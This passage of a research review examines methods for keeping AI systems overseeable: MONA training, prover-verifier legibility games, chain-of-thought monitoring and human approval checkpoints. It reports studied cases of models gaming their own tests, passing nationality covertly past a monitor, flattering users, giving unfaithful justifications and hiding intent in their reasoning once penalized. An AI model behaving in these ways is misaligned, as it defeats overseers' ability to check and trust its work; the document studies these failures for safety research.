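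Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but almost worthless. For a problem about sorting a list, the model wrote the same test ten times on an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It scored highly on its own tests but badly on the researchers' hidden tests, where the MONA model did better despite scoring lower on the tests it wrote itself. Without the hidden tests, a developer would have wrongly chosen the ordinarily trained model.

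It is not obvious why MONA worked here. Filan (2025), interviewing the co-author David Lindner for a podcast, pointed out that a trivial test is still a correct test, so a myopic model should have no reason to avoid writing one. Lindner replied that it would have no particular reason to write one either. He also suspected that the grader had given slightly higher scores to more thorough tests without being told to. MONA's success may have depended on those higher scores, but the team never ran the experiment with a score for correctness alone.

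In the other experiment, the model summarized an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points (0.7 − 0.3).

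Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's performance fell sharply, which showed that its summaries still carried nationality in some form. The MONA model scored about as high as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

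One run, in which the researchers reversed the penalty by mistake, suggests that the monitor didn't teach the model to hide things. The monitor rewarded mentions of nationality in that run, but the model still passed the information on covertly. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a model that gets information past a monitor, but it doesn't show that monitoring causes the concealment.

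The team also tried to study collusion, using two agents that bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but never settled on one, so the researchers could not find out whether MONA would have prevented collusion. The experiment therefore leaves open an important part of Christiano's story, in which the factory colludes with separate systems that audit it.

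### Keeping outcomes out of the approval

MONA stops working if the overseer's approval of a step depends on how that step turns out. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent was as myopic as before, but it hacked the reward again by learning to write summaries that led the frozen copy to use nationality.

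The same rule excludes the popular practice of labelling steps in mathematics by how often later attempts succeed. Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Where the approval comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task personally | Rejects good steps that the overseer could not follow up |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The overseer can misjudge the step |
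| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | It may foresee a high reward without revealing that a hack produces it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Almost the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | Identical to ordinary training |

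They expect the second option to be right in many cases, but governments and companies might prefer the third. A ministry that judged an AI adviser's steps by their predicted effect on approval ratings would still be rewarding whatever raised a proxy, only a little earlier than usual. Stuhlmüller and Byun's mixed adviser, which uses predicted metrics to break ties, has a milder form of the same weakness.

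Filan argued that the most dangerous overseer is a moderately perceptive one, who correctly expects a step to lead to a high reward but misses how it will do so. A less perceptive overseer wouldn't foresee the reward and would have no special reason to approve the step, while a more perceptive one would see how the reward comes about and could reject it. In Filan's example, an AI system proposes a new corporate structure, and the overseer can tell that it will make money but not that the money depends on something shady.

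Lindner thought such overseers would be uncommon. That seems optimistic for large institutions, where people often approve a goal and leave the methods to somebody else. Filan raised this kind of delegation too. An agent might propose handing the work to another optimizer, such as a program or a company, and the overseer might approve because its target looks sensible. Lindner agreed that this indirectly brings the outcome into the approval, and said the team had no general way to avoid it.

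### Flattery takes only one step

MONA does nothing about single-step hacks, which is its most important gap as a defence against drift toward proxies. Many ways of raising a measured quantity without furthering the real aim take only one step. A system can flatter a user, exaggerate a forecast, or send one person a misleading message about another, and MONA will reward it if the approver is fooled. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method cannot fix sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In the programming experiment, some programs listed the expected answer to every test. The researchers were able to discourage this by penalizing long programs because they had noticed the trick.

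Lindner describes ordinary training on human ratings as more or less MONA already, because developers usually optimize one response at a time. Existing chatbots trained this way can still become sycophantic. Short-sighted training guided by human approval can therefore still produce a chatbot that people rate highly because it agrees with them.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and less harmful, and more likely to make an agent useless than dangerous. This argument is more convincing for an agent that might disable a sensor than for a society slowly moving toward easily measured goals. In Christiano's account, many small distortions can add up without any of them being part of a plan.

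MONA would help more with the later part of his story, in which AI systems corrupt the sensors, audits and communications that might have exposed them. Such tampering usually takes preparation, and MONA removes the reward for preparing. But as with any process-based supervision, the approver still has to want accurate reports.

People can also reintroduce selection on outcomes when they choose between systems. A company could train all its AI advisers with MONA and then keep whichever one produced the best quarterly results. MONA does not prevent this, and repeating the selection over many rounds would favour some of the same tricks that ordinary training does.

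### Good moves that nobody would approve

MONA's developers concede that it would give up some good strategies along with the bad ones. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have foreseen its value.

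Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought the example overstated the problem. He said that strong players took the move seriously once they saw it, and that people can often make sense of AI's unusual openings after looking about ten moves ahead. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a bot that plays like a good amateur, to see how far the program could surpass the bot. Lindner liked the idea but had no plans to try it.

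There is some reason to expect a large improvement. Lindner often recognizes excellent research proposals he could not have thought of, and an agent could learn from that judgement. The paper also proves that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each step equals the value of letting the expert take over afterwards, whereas copying the expert could only match the expert's performance.

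How much a developer loses by adopting this method depends partly on the length of each step. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent could not do irreversible harm. For instance, a developer might let an agent work for an hour and then ask whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result. Longer steps leave more room for invention but also for single-step hacks. Approval also takes a lot of resources to collect, though it can help an agent find promising first steps sooner.

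MONA's developers advised against using it on the systems of early 2025. They thought companies could still notice and patch reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and Shah saw little serious hacking at the time, let alone multi-step hacking. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusted the monitor to catch them all. They also expected the advice to stop applying as AI systems became more capable, especially if models seemed able to copy themselves.

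### Judging a step without knowing the project

Steven Byrnes expects this training to sacrifice much more than a few strokes of genius. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), he examines a version he learned from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. An AI system thinks for a while without access to the outside world and then proposes a step, such as sending an email. Most steps go ahead without affecting training. Occasionally an auditor stops one, judges how sensible it looks without carrying it out, and uses the judgement to train only the thinking behind that step.

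Byrnes accepts that this kind of training would stop developers from accidentally rewarding an AI system for acquiring money or influence without their knowledge. His main objection is that the system might not get anything done. He imagines an employee who believes that the world will end as soon as they press Send, and that their boss will then judge whether the email seemed like a good idea. Unlike a lazy or corrupt worker, who still expects to deal with some consequences next week, this employee writes every email purely to impress the boss.

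Suppose such a system is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel in its bolts. This could be the right question, but an auditor who has not followed the design cannot distinguish it from a thousand, or a million, similar questions that lead nowhere. The system is not optimising for a good aeroplane, so only the auditor's judgement can steer it towards the useful question. To judge well, the auditor would need to know most of what the system has learned while working on the design, so a proper audit would nearly amount to redoing the project.

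Gathering information is particularly difficult under this kind of training. In another of Byrnes's examples, the system proposes spending $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor cannot see whether it is unsure, so training will favour purchases that look informative to the auditor, which may not resolve the system's own confusion. Byrnes concludes that the alignment tax is "potentially infinite", meaning that the system might be unable to achieve anything significant.

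This conclusion assumes that advanced AI will learn roughly as a human brain does within a lifetime, and he acknowledges that his argument may not apply to language models. He thought the tax on 2023 systems might be zero or even negative.

The proof that MONA can match an expert does not resolve his objection, because it assumes an approver who values every situation exactly as the expert would. Shah gives a better reply in the comments on his team's post. He says that the overseer sees the history of the task, and that he would usually also show them the immediate effect of each action. An agent booking a restaurant table might win approval for clicking the wrong link, but the overseer would then approve going back, so the agent would still book the table, if a bit inefficiently.

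That works because the history is short and the mistake is obvious. Designing an aeroplane or running an economic policy for ten years is much harder to follow. The tax probably rises with how much an agent has to learn during a project, so it would be heaviest on the long, hard-to-measure work that most needs protection. The experiments with language models cannot test this because each task had only two steps.

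### How good the approver has to be

Karnofsky (2022) is more hopeful, partly because he needs the method to work only for specific jobs. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, he imagines a company that is about to build extremely powerful AI and has between six months and two years to take precautions. It could train some systems on human approval of their plans and rarely or never on the results. He expects these systems to be less useful than the company's best, but also less dangerous. The company could use them for jobs such as safety research or checking its other systems. Even if they were much less useful overall, using them might be worthwhile if they did those jobs well enough.

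The two also disagree about AI systems that behave well throughout training but pursue something else once circumstances change. In a comment that Byrnes quotes, Karnofsky calls this "noticeably less likely" than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes, assuming developers train on approval. Byrnes thinks it remains a massive problem. A system that predicts an auditor's opinion has to think about the future, because the auditor does, and it could develop long-term goals of its own in the process.

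Karnofsky and Byrnes agree that approval training teaches a system to propose steps that look better than they are. Karnofsky doubts that this habit would lead an AI system to seize control, and Byrnes finds that persuasive. But this is much less reassuring about drift toward proxies, where the problem would mostly be steps that look better than they are.

Little new evidence has appeared on how well MONA works with realistic approvers. Lindner said in 2025 that he most wanted to see it tested on practical tasks. His team had tried some, but the language-model agents of the time were too weak to learn them by any method. The core team has since moved on to other work.

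Heath's follow-up returned to the camera game and replaced the exact approval with approval learned from examples. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath thinks this low rate mostly reflects too little training. The runs had at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. To build the approver, Heath trained one model to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and subtracted the second prediction from the first. This requires labelled examples of the hack, which a real approver might lack, whereas MONA is attractive largely because the overseer doesn't have to recognize a hack.

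## Reasoning and answers that people can check

An overseer can reject a bad step only if they can see what is wrong with it. In Byrnes's aeroplane example, the auditor could not find the faults without redoing almost the whole project. Training AI systems to produce work that is easier to check might make the auditor's job manageable.

An output or line of reasoning is legible if a less capable checker can tell whether it is right. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of courts, which publish written opinions so that others can examine the reasons for a decision.

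Legibility is easy to confuse with explanation and faithfulness. An explanation describes how a model works or how it reached its answer, and it can be accurate but too complicated to use. Stated reasoning is faithful if it is the reasoning the model used. If a student copies an answer and then writes a correct proof of it, the proof is legible but not faithful. A student who admits to guessing is being faithful, but the reader still can't tell whether the guess is right.

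Fluent explanations can make checking worse. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites research in which explanations from language models made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing.

### What makes an answer checkable

Suppose an AI system claims that 391 is not a prime number and offers 17 × 23 as evidence. Anyone who can multiply can check this. An honest system can always find such evidence, because every whole number above 1 that isn't prime is the product of two smaller whole numbers. No prime is, so a dishonest system can never pass one off as non-prime. The checker doesn't need to know how the system found the factors, and the evidence doesn't show it.

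Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by these two properties. They call the system that offers solutions the prover and the checker the verifier:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover always gives a correct solution, and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

A verifier who accepted every confident paragraph would satisfy the second half of completeness but fail soundness, and one who rejected everything would be sound but useless. Real verifiers fall short on both counts, so the researchers look for a high rate of solutions that are both correct and accepted, and a low rate of accepted errors under a limited range of attacks.

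People can sometimes check a large claim through a series of small checks. Zhang and colleagues imagine an organizer checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule must meet 20 requirements and violates one, checking five at random will expose the problem 25% of the time. More checks reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule, but they also increase the risk of rejecting a good one by mistake. If the AI system's answer and the person's check are both correct in 98% of rounds, the chance of getting through 20 rounds without an error is about 67%.

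Their guarantees apply only to statements that are definitely true or false, such as "this schedule has no conflicts". They probably do not cover "this policy will make the city a better place to live". An adviser's work on the policy may still contain many claims about costs, laws and past results that people could check while leaving the larger judgement open.

### A game between a prover and a weaker verifier

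Training a model only to get the right answer can make its work harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, rewarded a model for correct final answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution could reliably tell right from wrong in the starting model's work, but they became slower and less accurate as the model's training continued. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

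The researchers' remedy was a game between two language models, a prover and a verifier. The verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. Before each problem, the researchers told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. It earned rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when helpful and with incorrect ones when sneaky.

In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to score the correct ones higher. They then froze the verifier and trained the prover against it in both roles. Afterwards they added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and returned both models to their starting states before the next round. Because the next verifier had been trained on the earlier tricks, the sneaky prover had to find new ones.

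The most successful reward compared the verifier's score for each solution with its average score for that problem. If *V*′ is the difference, the prover received:

| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| More convincing than average, and right for the role | *V*′ |
| More convincing than average, but wrong for the role | −*V*′ |
| No more convincing than average | −1 |

This rule sometimes penalizes a helpful prover more for a correct but unconvincing solution than for an incorrect one. An unconvincing correct solution earns −1, while an incorrect one that is slightly more convincing than average loses only a fraction of a point. The researchers used this rule because a reward that put correctness first worked less well in training. The rule may also have reduced the prover's accuracy somewhat.

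The sneaky prover generally needed more training to fool the verifier as the rounds went on. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were sound except for subtle flaws. The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, which surprised the researchers because they had trained that prover to convince only a small model. The contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, though this finding comes from a pilot study that may have had design flaws.

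By the end of training, the helpful prover solved more problems than the starting model, and people could check its work about as well. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of the two trained models at 60% and 80%, respectively. This gap is called the legibility tax, a form of alignment tax in which a developer gives up accuracy for work that people can check.

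The method's success also depended on how much weaker the verifier was than the prover. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check. When the two had equal computation, the prover solved many problems but its work was still hard to read, perhaps because it could predict the verifier's mistakes. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases. But if they are right that a verifier can be too weak, humans could eventually fall too far behind AI systems for this kind of training to help them check answers.

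Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. Developers do something similar when they train chatbots on a model's predictions of human ratings. The verifier became harder to fool, but contractors did not get significantly better at judging the solutions, again in a possibly flawed pilot. A higher score from an automated checker therefore doesn't establish that people can check the work.

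The mathematical justification for the game assumes idealized players, and real neural networks come with no such guarantee. If provers can adopt any strategy and the verifier commits to its strategy first, the game's stable outcomes are exactly those in which the verifier can be convinced of every correct answer and no wrong one. The game also needs problems with known answers, because developers must tell the verifier which solutions are wrong. Where answers are too expensive or difficult to collect, developers would have to hope that models trained on a wide range of checkable problems also wrote clearly about the others. Kirchner and colleagues trained on only one kind of problem, so they could not test this.

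### Having a second model write up the answer

The original game may overstate the legibility tax because the prover had to use the same text to work out an answer and to convince the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model work in whatever way was most accurate and training another to write up the result.

Kim and Lee tested this idea in February 2026. They trained a solver for correctness alone and then left it unchanged. A translator learned to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier would accept it, while a sneaky translator learned to argue for wrong answers. They measured accuracy on 1,024 problems:

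| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss in accuracy almost disappeared. However, the models were small, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier. The problems were again grade-school mathematics, and the study did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. Kim and Lee observed only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured. They also acknowledge that the older game may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof. A version that let the prover reason first might lose less accuracy, even without a translator.

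Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" only in the sense that its final answer matches the solver's. It can replace every step of the solver's reasoning with a different argument. It is also supposed to keep the solver's answer when that answer is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. The verifier then has to detect that the argument fails.

A translation therefore does not show why the solver answered as it did. In mathematics this rarely matters, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how somebody found the answer. It matters more for advice, where several recommendations may be defensible. Suppose a city's AI system recommends closing a neighbourhood police desk because fewer people will then report crimes. A translator could justify the closure with accurate figures on rent and staffing. An auditor could confirm every sentence of that justification without discovering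 that the system recommended the closure to lower reported crime.

### Reading a model's reasoning for signs of its aims

A system's original reasoning may reveal motives that a translated answer hides. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Its monitorability is how well a person or another AI system can use it to detect dangerous behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by a group including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, describes this monitorability as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety.

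OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) explains why monitoring a model's reasoning is attractive. People can't realistically review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer than they are. But a model may write "Let's hack" in its reasoning before it cheats on a coding task, and a second model can flag this for people to investigate.

Monitoring can work even if the written reasoning isn't completely faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) requires only that when a model carries out a harmful action that takes reasoning, the incriminating reasoning appears in a form the monitor can read. The model can omit other influences on its answer, as long as it cannot work out a complicated harmful plan without writing it down.

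When models explain their reasoning, they sometimes omit things that influenced their answers. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints supported, the models often invented justifications for those answers.

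A hint can shape a model's written steps without being mentioned, so an explanation that omits the hint isn't always hiding its influence. Exame cites work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava in which, for some models, other tests of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint. Using a hint also takes little reasoning, so hint tests are weak evidence about complicated plans. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring can fail even when a model needs its written reasoning to perform the behaviour. The experiments used harmless behaviour in place of dangerous behaviour, so they don't show how often a dangerous plan would escape notice.

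A monitor can also perform worse when it is given a model's reasoning as well as its actions. Exame describes a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when given only the earlier model's actions, and 51% when also given the full reasoning. OpenAI's technical report does not explain the difference or give the number of records. The institute warned that models from one family may share blind spots, and a plausible rationale might also have made bad actions seem acceptable. In other tests, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. An overseer could run the monitor both ways and investigate if either run raises an alarm, but this would require more computation and probably produce more false alarms.

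### When training penalizes what the model writes

OpenAI tried penalizing a model for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, and found that most of the misbehaviour continued while the model learned to hide its intent. The company advised developers not to put strong training pressure directly on reasoning.

Google later measured a similar effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines an existing training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the findings:

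| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Rose 26% |
| Terms related to hacking | Fell 61% |
| Share of hacks taken without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model's reward hacking probably became more common, judging by its solutions, even though the number of openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%. An observer who counted only those discussions might have concluded that the model was cheating less. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. Google analysed one small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the numbers could be quite different elsewhere.

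At the start of training, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts, so the ones it discussed openly were a useful proxy for all of them. Training against that discussion weakened the connection. Training for legibility can fail in the same way, because a model may learn to produce whatever a grader associates with clear and honest reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* acknowledges that a model could get a perfect score on the paper's measure by listing every factor as influential. The model in Arunkumar and colleagues' access-policy experiment similarly learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features.

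Developers can avoid training on monitors' judgements, which is Google's stated policy, but they also have to avoid doing so by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes, at least the second such incident at the company. Outside auditors have good reason to ask how a company keeps a model's reasoning separate from grading.

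Even completely hiding a model's reasoning from the judge that scores its output may not be enough to protect the reasoning. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in which a judge that never saw the reasoning penalized a model for mentioning certain things in its final output. This training can also change the reasoning, because the same model writes both texts. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that a flawed task reward can also make the reasoning less useful to monitors. A developer who rewards the wrong outcome can therefore lose some of the evidence that would have revealed the mistake.

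Using a second model to write for readers could reduce some of this pressure. OpenAI suggested leaving the original reasoning unrestricted for monitoring and showing users a version that a separate model has summarized or cleaned up. Kirchner and colleagues similarly recommended translation because training the reasoning itself to be legible might encourage a model to hide its intent. An overseer would still need access to the original, because the cleaned-up version has the same weakness as Kim and Lee's translations.

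### The cost of keeping reasoning readable

Monitoring works best when models need to write out their reasoning and have little ability to disguise it. Evidence from early 2026 suggests that this ability is limited. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which models had to follow instructions about how to reason, such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome". Most models succeeded less than 10% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

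There are exceptions. Cheng noted in October that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from Google's safety report that Argon's reasoning is readable by default but that it can often defeat monitoring when it has a reason to. Defeating monitoring hurts its performance on hard tasks, which gives overseers some protection on the work where they may need it most.

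Newer models also increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out detailed intermediate steps, according to an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, summarized by the Russian business magazine Инк. The causes include greater ability, design choices, training methods and efforts to save computation. The study also found that models with more control over their reasoning weren't always better at evading monitors, so this control is only an indirect sign of danger.

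A developer who wants readable reasoning may face a monitorability tax, the extra cost of using a system that people can monitor more easily. Инк reports earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model that reasoned at length sometimes matched a stronger one that wrote less. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation. Leike's way of measuring an alignment tax fits this case well because the developer can compare how much computation each model needs for equally good results. For a company that handles millions of requests, longer reasoning could mean higher bills and slower answers.

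Developers also have an incentive to train on the reasoning despite the risk. OpenAI found that this may improve performance in the short run, so a developer who refrains could fall behind a rival who doesn't. Customers would see the better performance immediately, but would struggle to notice that the rival's reasoning had become less informative.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish evidence on five conditions that monitoring depends on. If several indicators got worse, the earliest failure in the chain would show where monitoring first broke down. The proposal specifies what developers should disclose but lets them use the best measurement available at the time. This makes it harder for the whole industry to optimize one fixed score, but it could let a company choose the measurement that makes its model look easiest to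 monitor.

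## Human approval points in automated institutions

A readable explanation offers no protection if the process goes ahead before anyone has read it, so a checkpoint stops the process until a person has understood and approved the next step. The approval is meaningful only if that person can understand the proposal, has time to do so, and can refuse without being penalised.

Many systems with a human overseer do not have to wait for that person's approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people in the loop, who approve each decision; people on the loop, who monitor a system and step in when something looks wrong; and people over the loop, who set objectives and review overall performance. Monitoring alone is not an approval point, because the process continues unless the person acts. Setting objectives is one only if the system must wait for approval before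 its objectives change.

### Three decisions

Suppose an AI system recommends stopping a man's housing benefit because his bank records suggest undeclared income. A caseworker is a real check on the system if she can see the transactions, has half an hour for the file and can reject the recommendation with one click. She may notice that the supposed income was a loan from his sister.

Now suppose the office requires caseworkers to write a page of justification whenever they overrule the system, and counts each overruling against them at their annual review. They still understand the files and have time to read them, but many will learn to approve anything that isn't outrageous. Even a small burden can have this effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct wrong ones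 when doing so took extra effort.

A person has no time to review each order from a program that buys and sells within milliseconds. Requiring approval for every order would either ruin the strategy or teach traders to approve orders without looking. Human approval has to come at a slower step, such as before the firm launches a new strategy or raises the limit on its losses. If the firm later lets the program revise its own strategy every hour, the approver will again have too little time to review the changes, even though the firm's rules still require approval.

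When a city council has weeks to consider a budget drafted by AI and can vote against it, the main weakness is that councillors may not understand the budget. The draft might cut street patrols because of a forecast that reported crime will keep falling, and councillors might never learn that the forecast depends on people giving up on reporting crimes. If the draft instead arrives the night before a legal deadline, it can also be hard to refuse, because voting no might leave the city unable to pay its staff.

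In each case the records would show a named person approving the decision, whether or not the conditions held, so approval given without real review is hard to detect from outside.

### Where approval could interrupt the drift

A checkpoint preserves some of the human reasoning that Christiano expects trial and error to replace, because someone has to consider, before the next step is taken, whether it serves the aim. It also gives people a chance to notice when a proxy is failing. For example, a caseworker who keeps finding honest claimants among the suspected frauds has reason to doubt the agency's figures on fraud prevented.

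Human approval points on targets, budgets and the retraining of AI systems influence an institution's direction more than those on individual cases, which mostly protect individuals. Someone who reviews one file at a time may find every decision defensible and never learn that an agency has started to favour claims it can close quickly. The officials who approve the agency's targets are better placed to change course, but they need to hear what caseworkers are finding.

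All of this assumes that reviewers notice when something is wrong, which researchers have tested many times.

### How often reviewers notice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Psychologists first described it in aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a simulated engine fire in which 75% of pilots followed an incorrect automated checklist, while 25% made the mistake with a traditional checklist.

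Radiologists have shown a similar weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 of them rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Expertise is therefore only partial protection, though these figures don't predict error rates in practice, because the product was imaginary and made far more mistakes than a hospital would tolerate.

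Training people to use AI may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician summarizes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound advice.

Some groups resist wrong AI advice better than others. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public switched from their own answer to an AI system's wrong one in 9.0% of cases, while cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. However, the cadets were no more likely than the public to accept correct advice. A reviewer who is good at rejecting bad proposals may therefore still delay good ones.

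Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They found that explanations often make users more accepting of a system without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust. Putting more effort into verification helped, which is a good argument for asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the system's.

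Some evidence suggests that people do not always defer to automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs, while five of the nine tested online workers with little knowledge of the task or stake in it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics where statistical analysis could not distinguish notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from notes by doctors who had not. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot, but it does not show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

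Laboratory studies with online workers probably exaggerate how careless a conscientious official would be. But they also leave out much of what wears officials down, such as reviewing the thousandth similar case or having a manager who wants the backlog cleared. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, so how often working reviewers miss errors is largely unknown.

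Governments have relied heavily on human reviewers. Green (2021) examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies give agencies a false sense of security. The policies also make it easier to blame front-line staff for a bad algorithm's failures, because staff approved each decision.

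### When the machine is better than its reviewer

A reviewer must catch errors without overruling good recommendations, which can do as much harm. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results spread. The combination did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

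The average includes both gains and losses. People and the AI system together did better than either alone where people were the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI system alone where the AI system was better (*g* = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

Two of the tasks they discuss, which came from the same research team, illustrate this:

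| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine.

These experiments mostly predate chatbots, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappears with newer systems in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers' automated review of 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, but this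 is a correlation across very different experiments, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

The findings are less discouraging for human checkpoints than they look, because every experiment needed a measurable definition of good performance. AI systems will increasingly beat their reviewers wherever such a definition exists. A reviewer who changes an AI system's estimate of next year's tax revenue may well make it worse, but might know much better than the system whether residents would accept a cut to libraries. It makes sense to ask reviewers about aims and local conditions, and to check the calculations in other ways.

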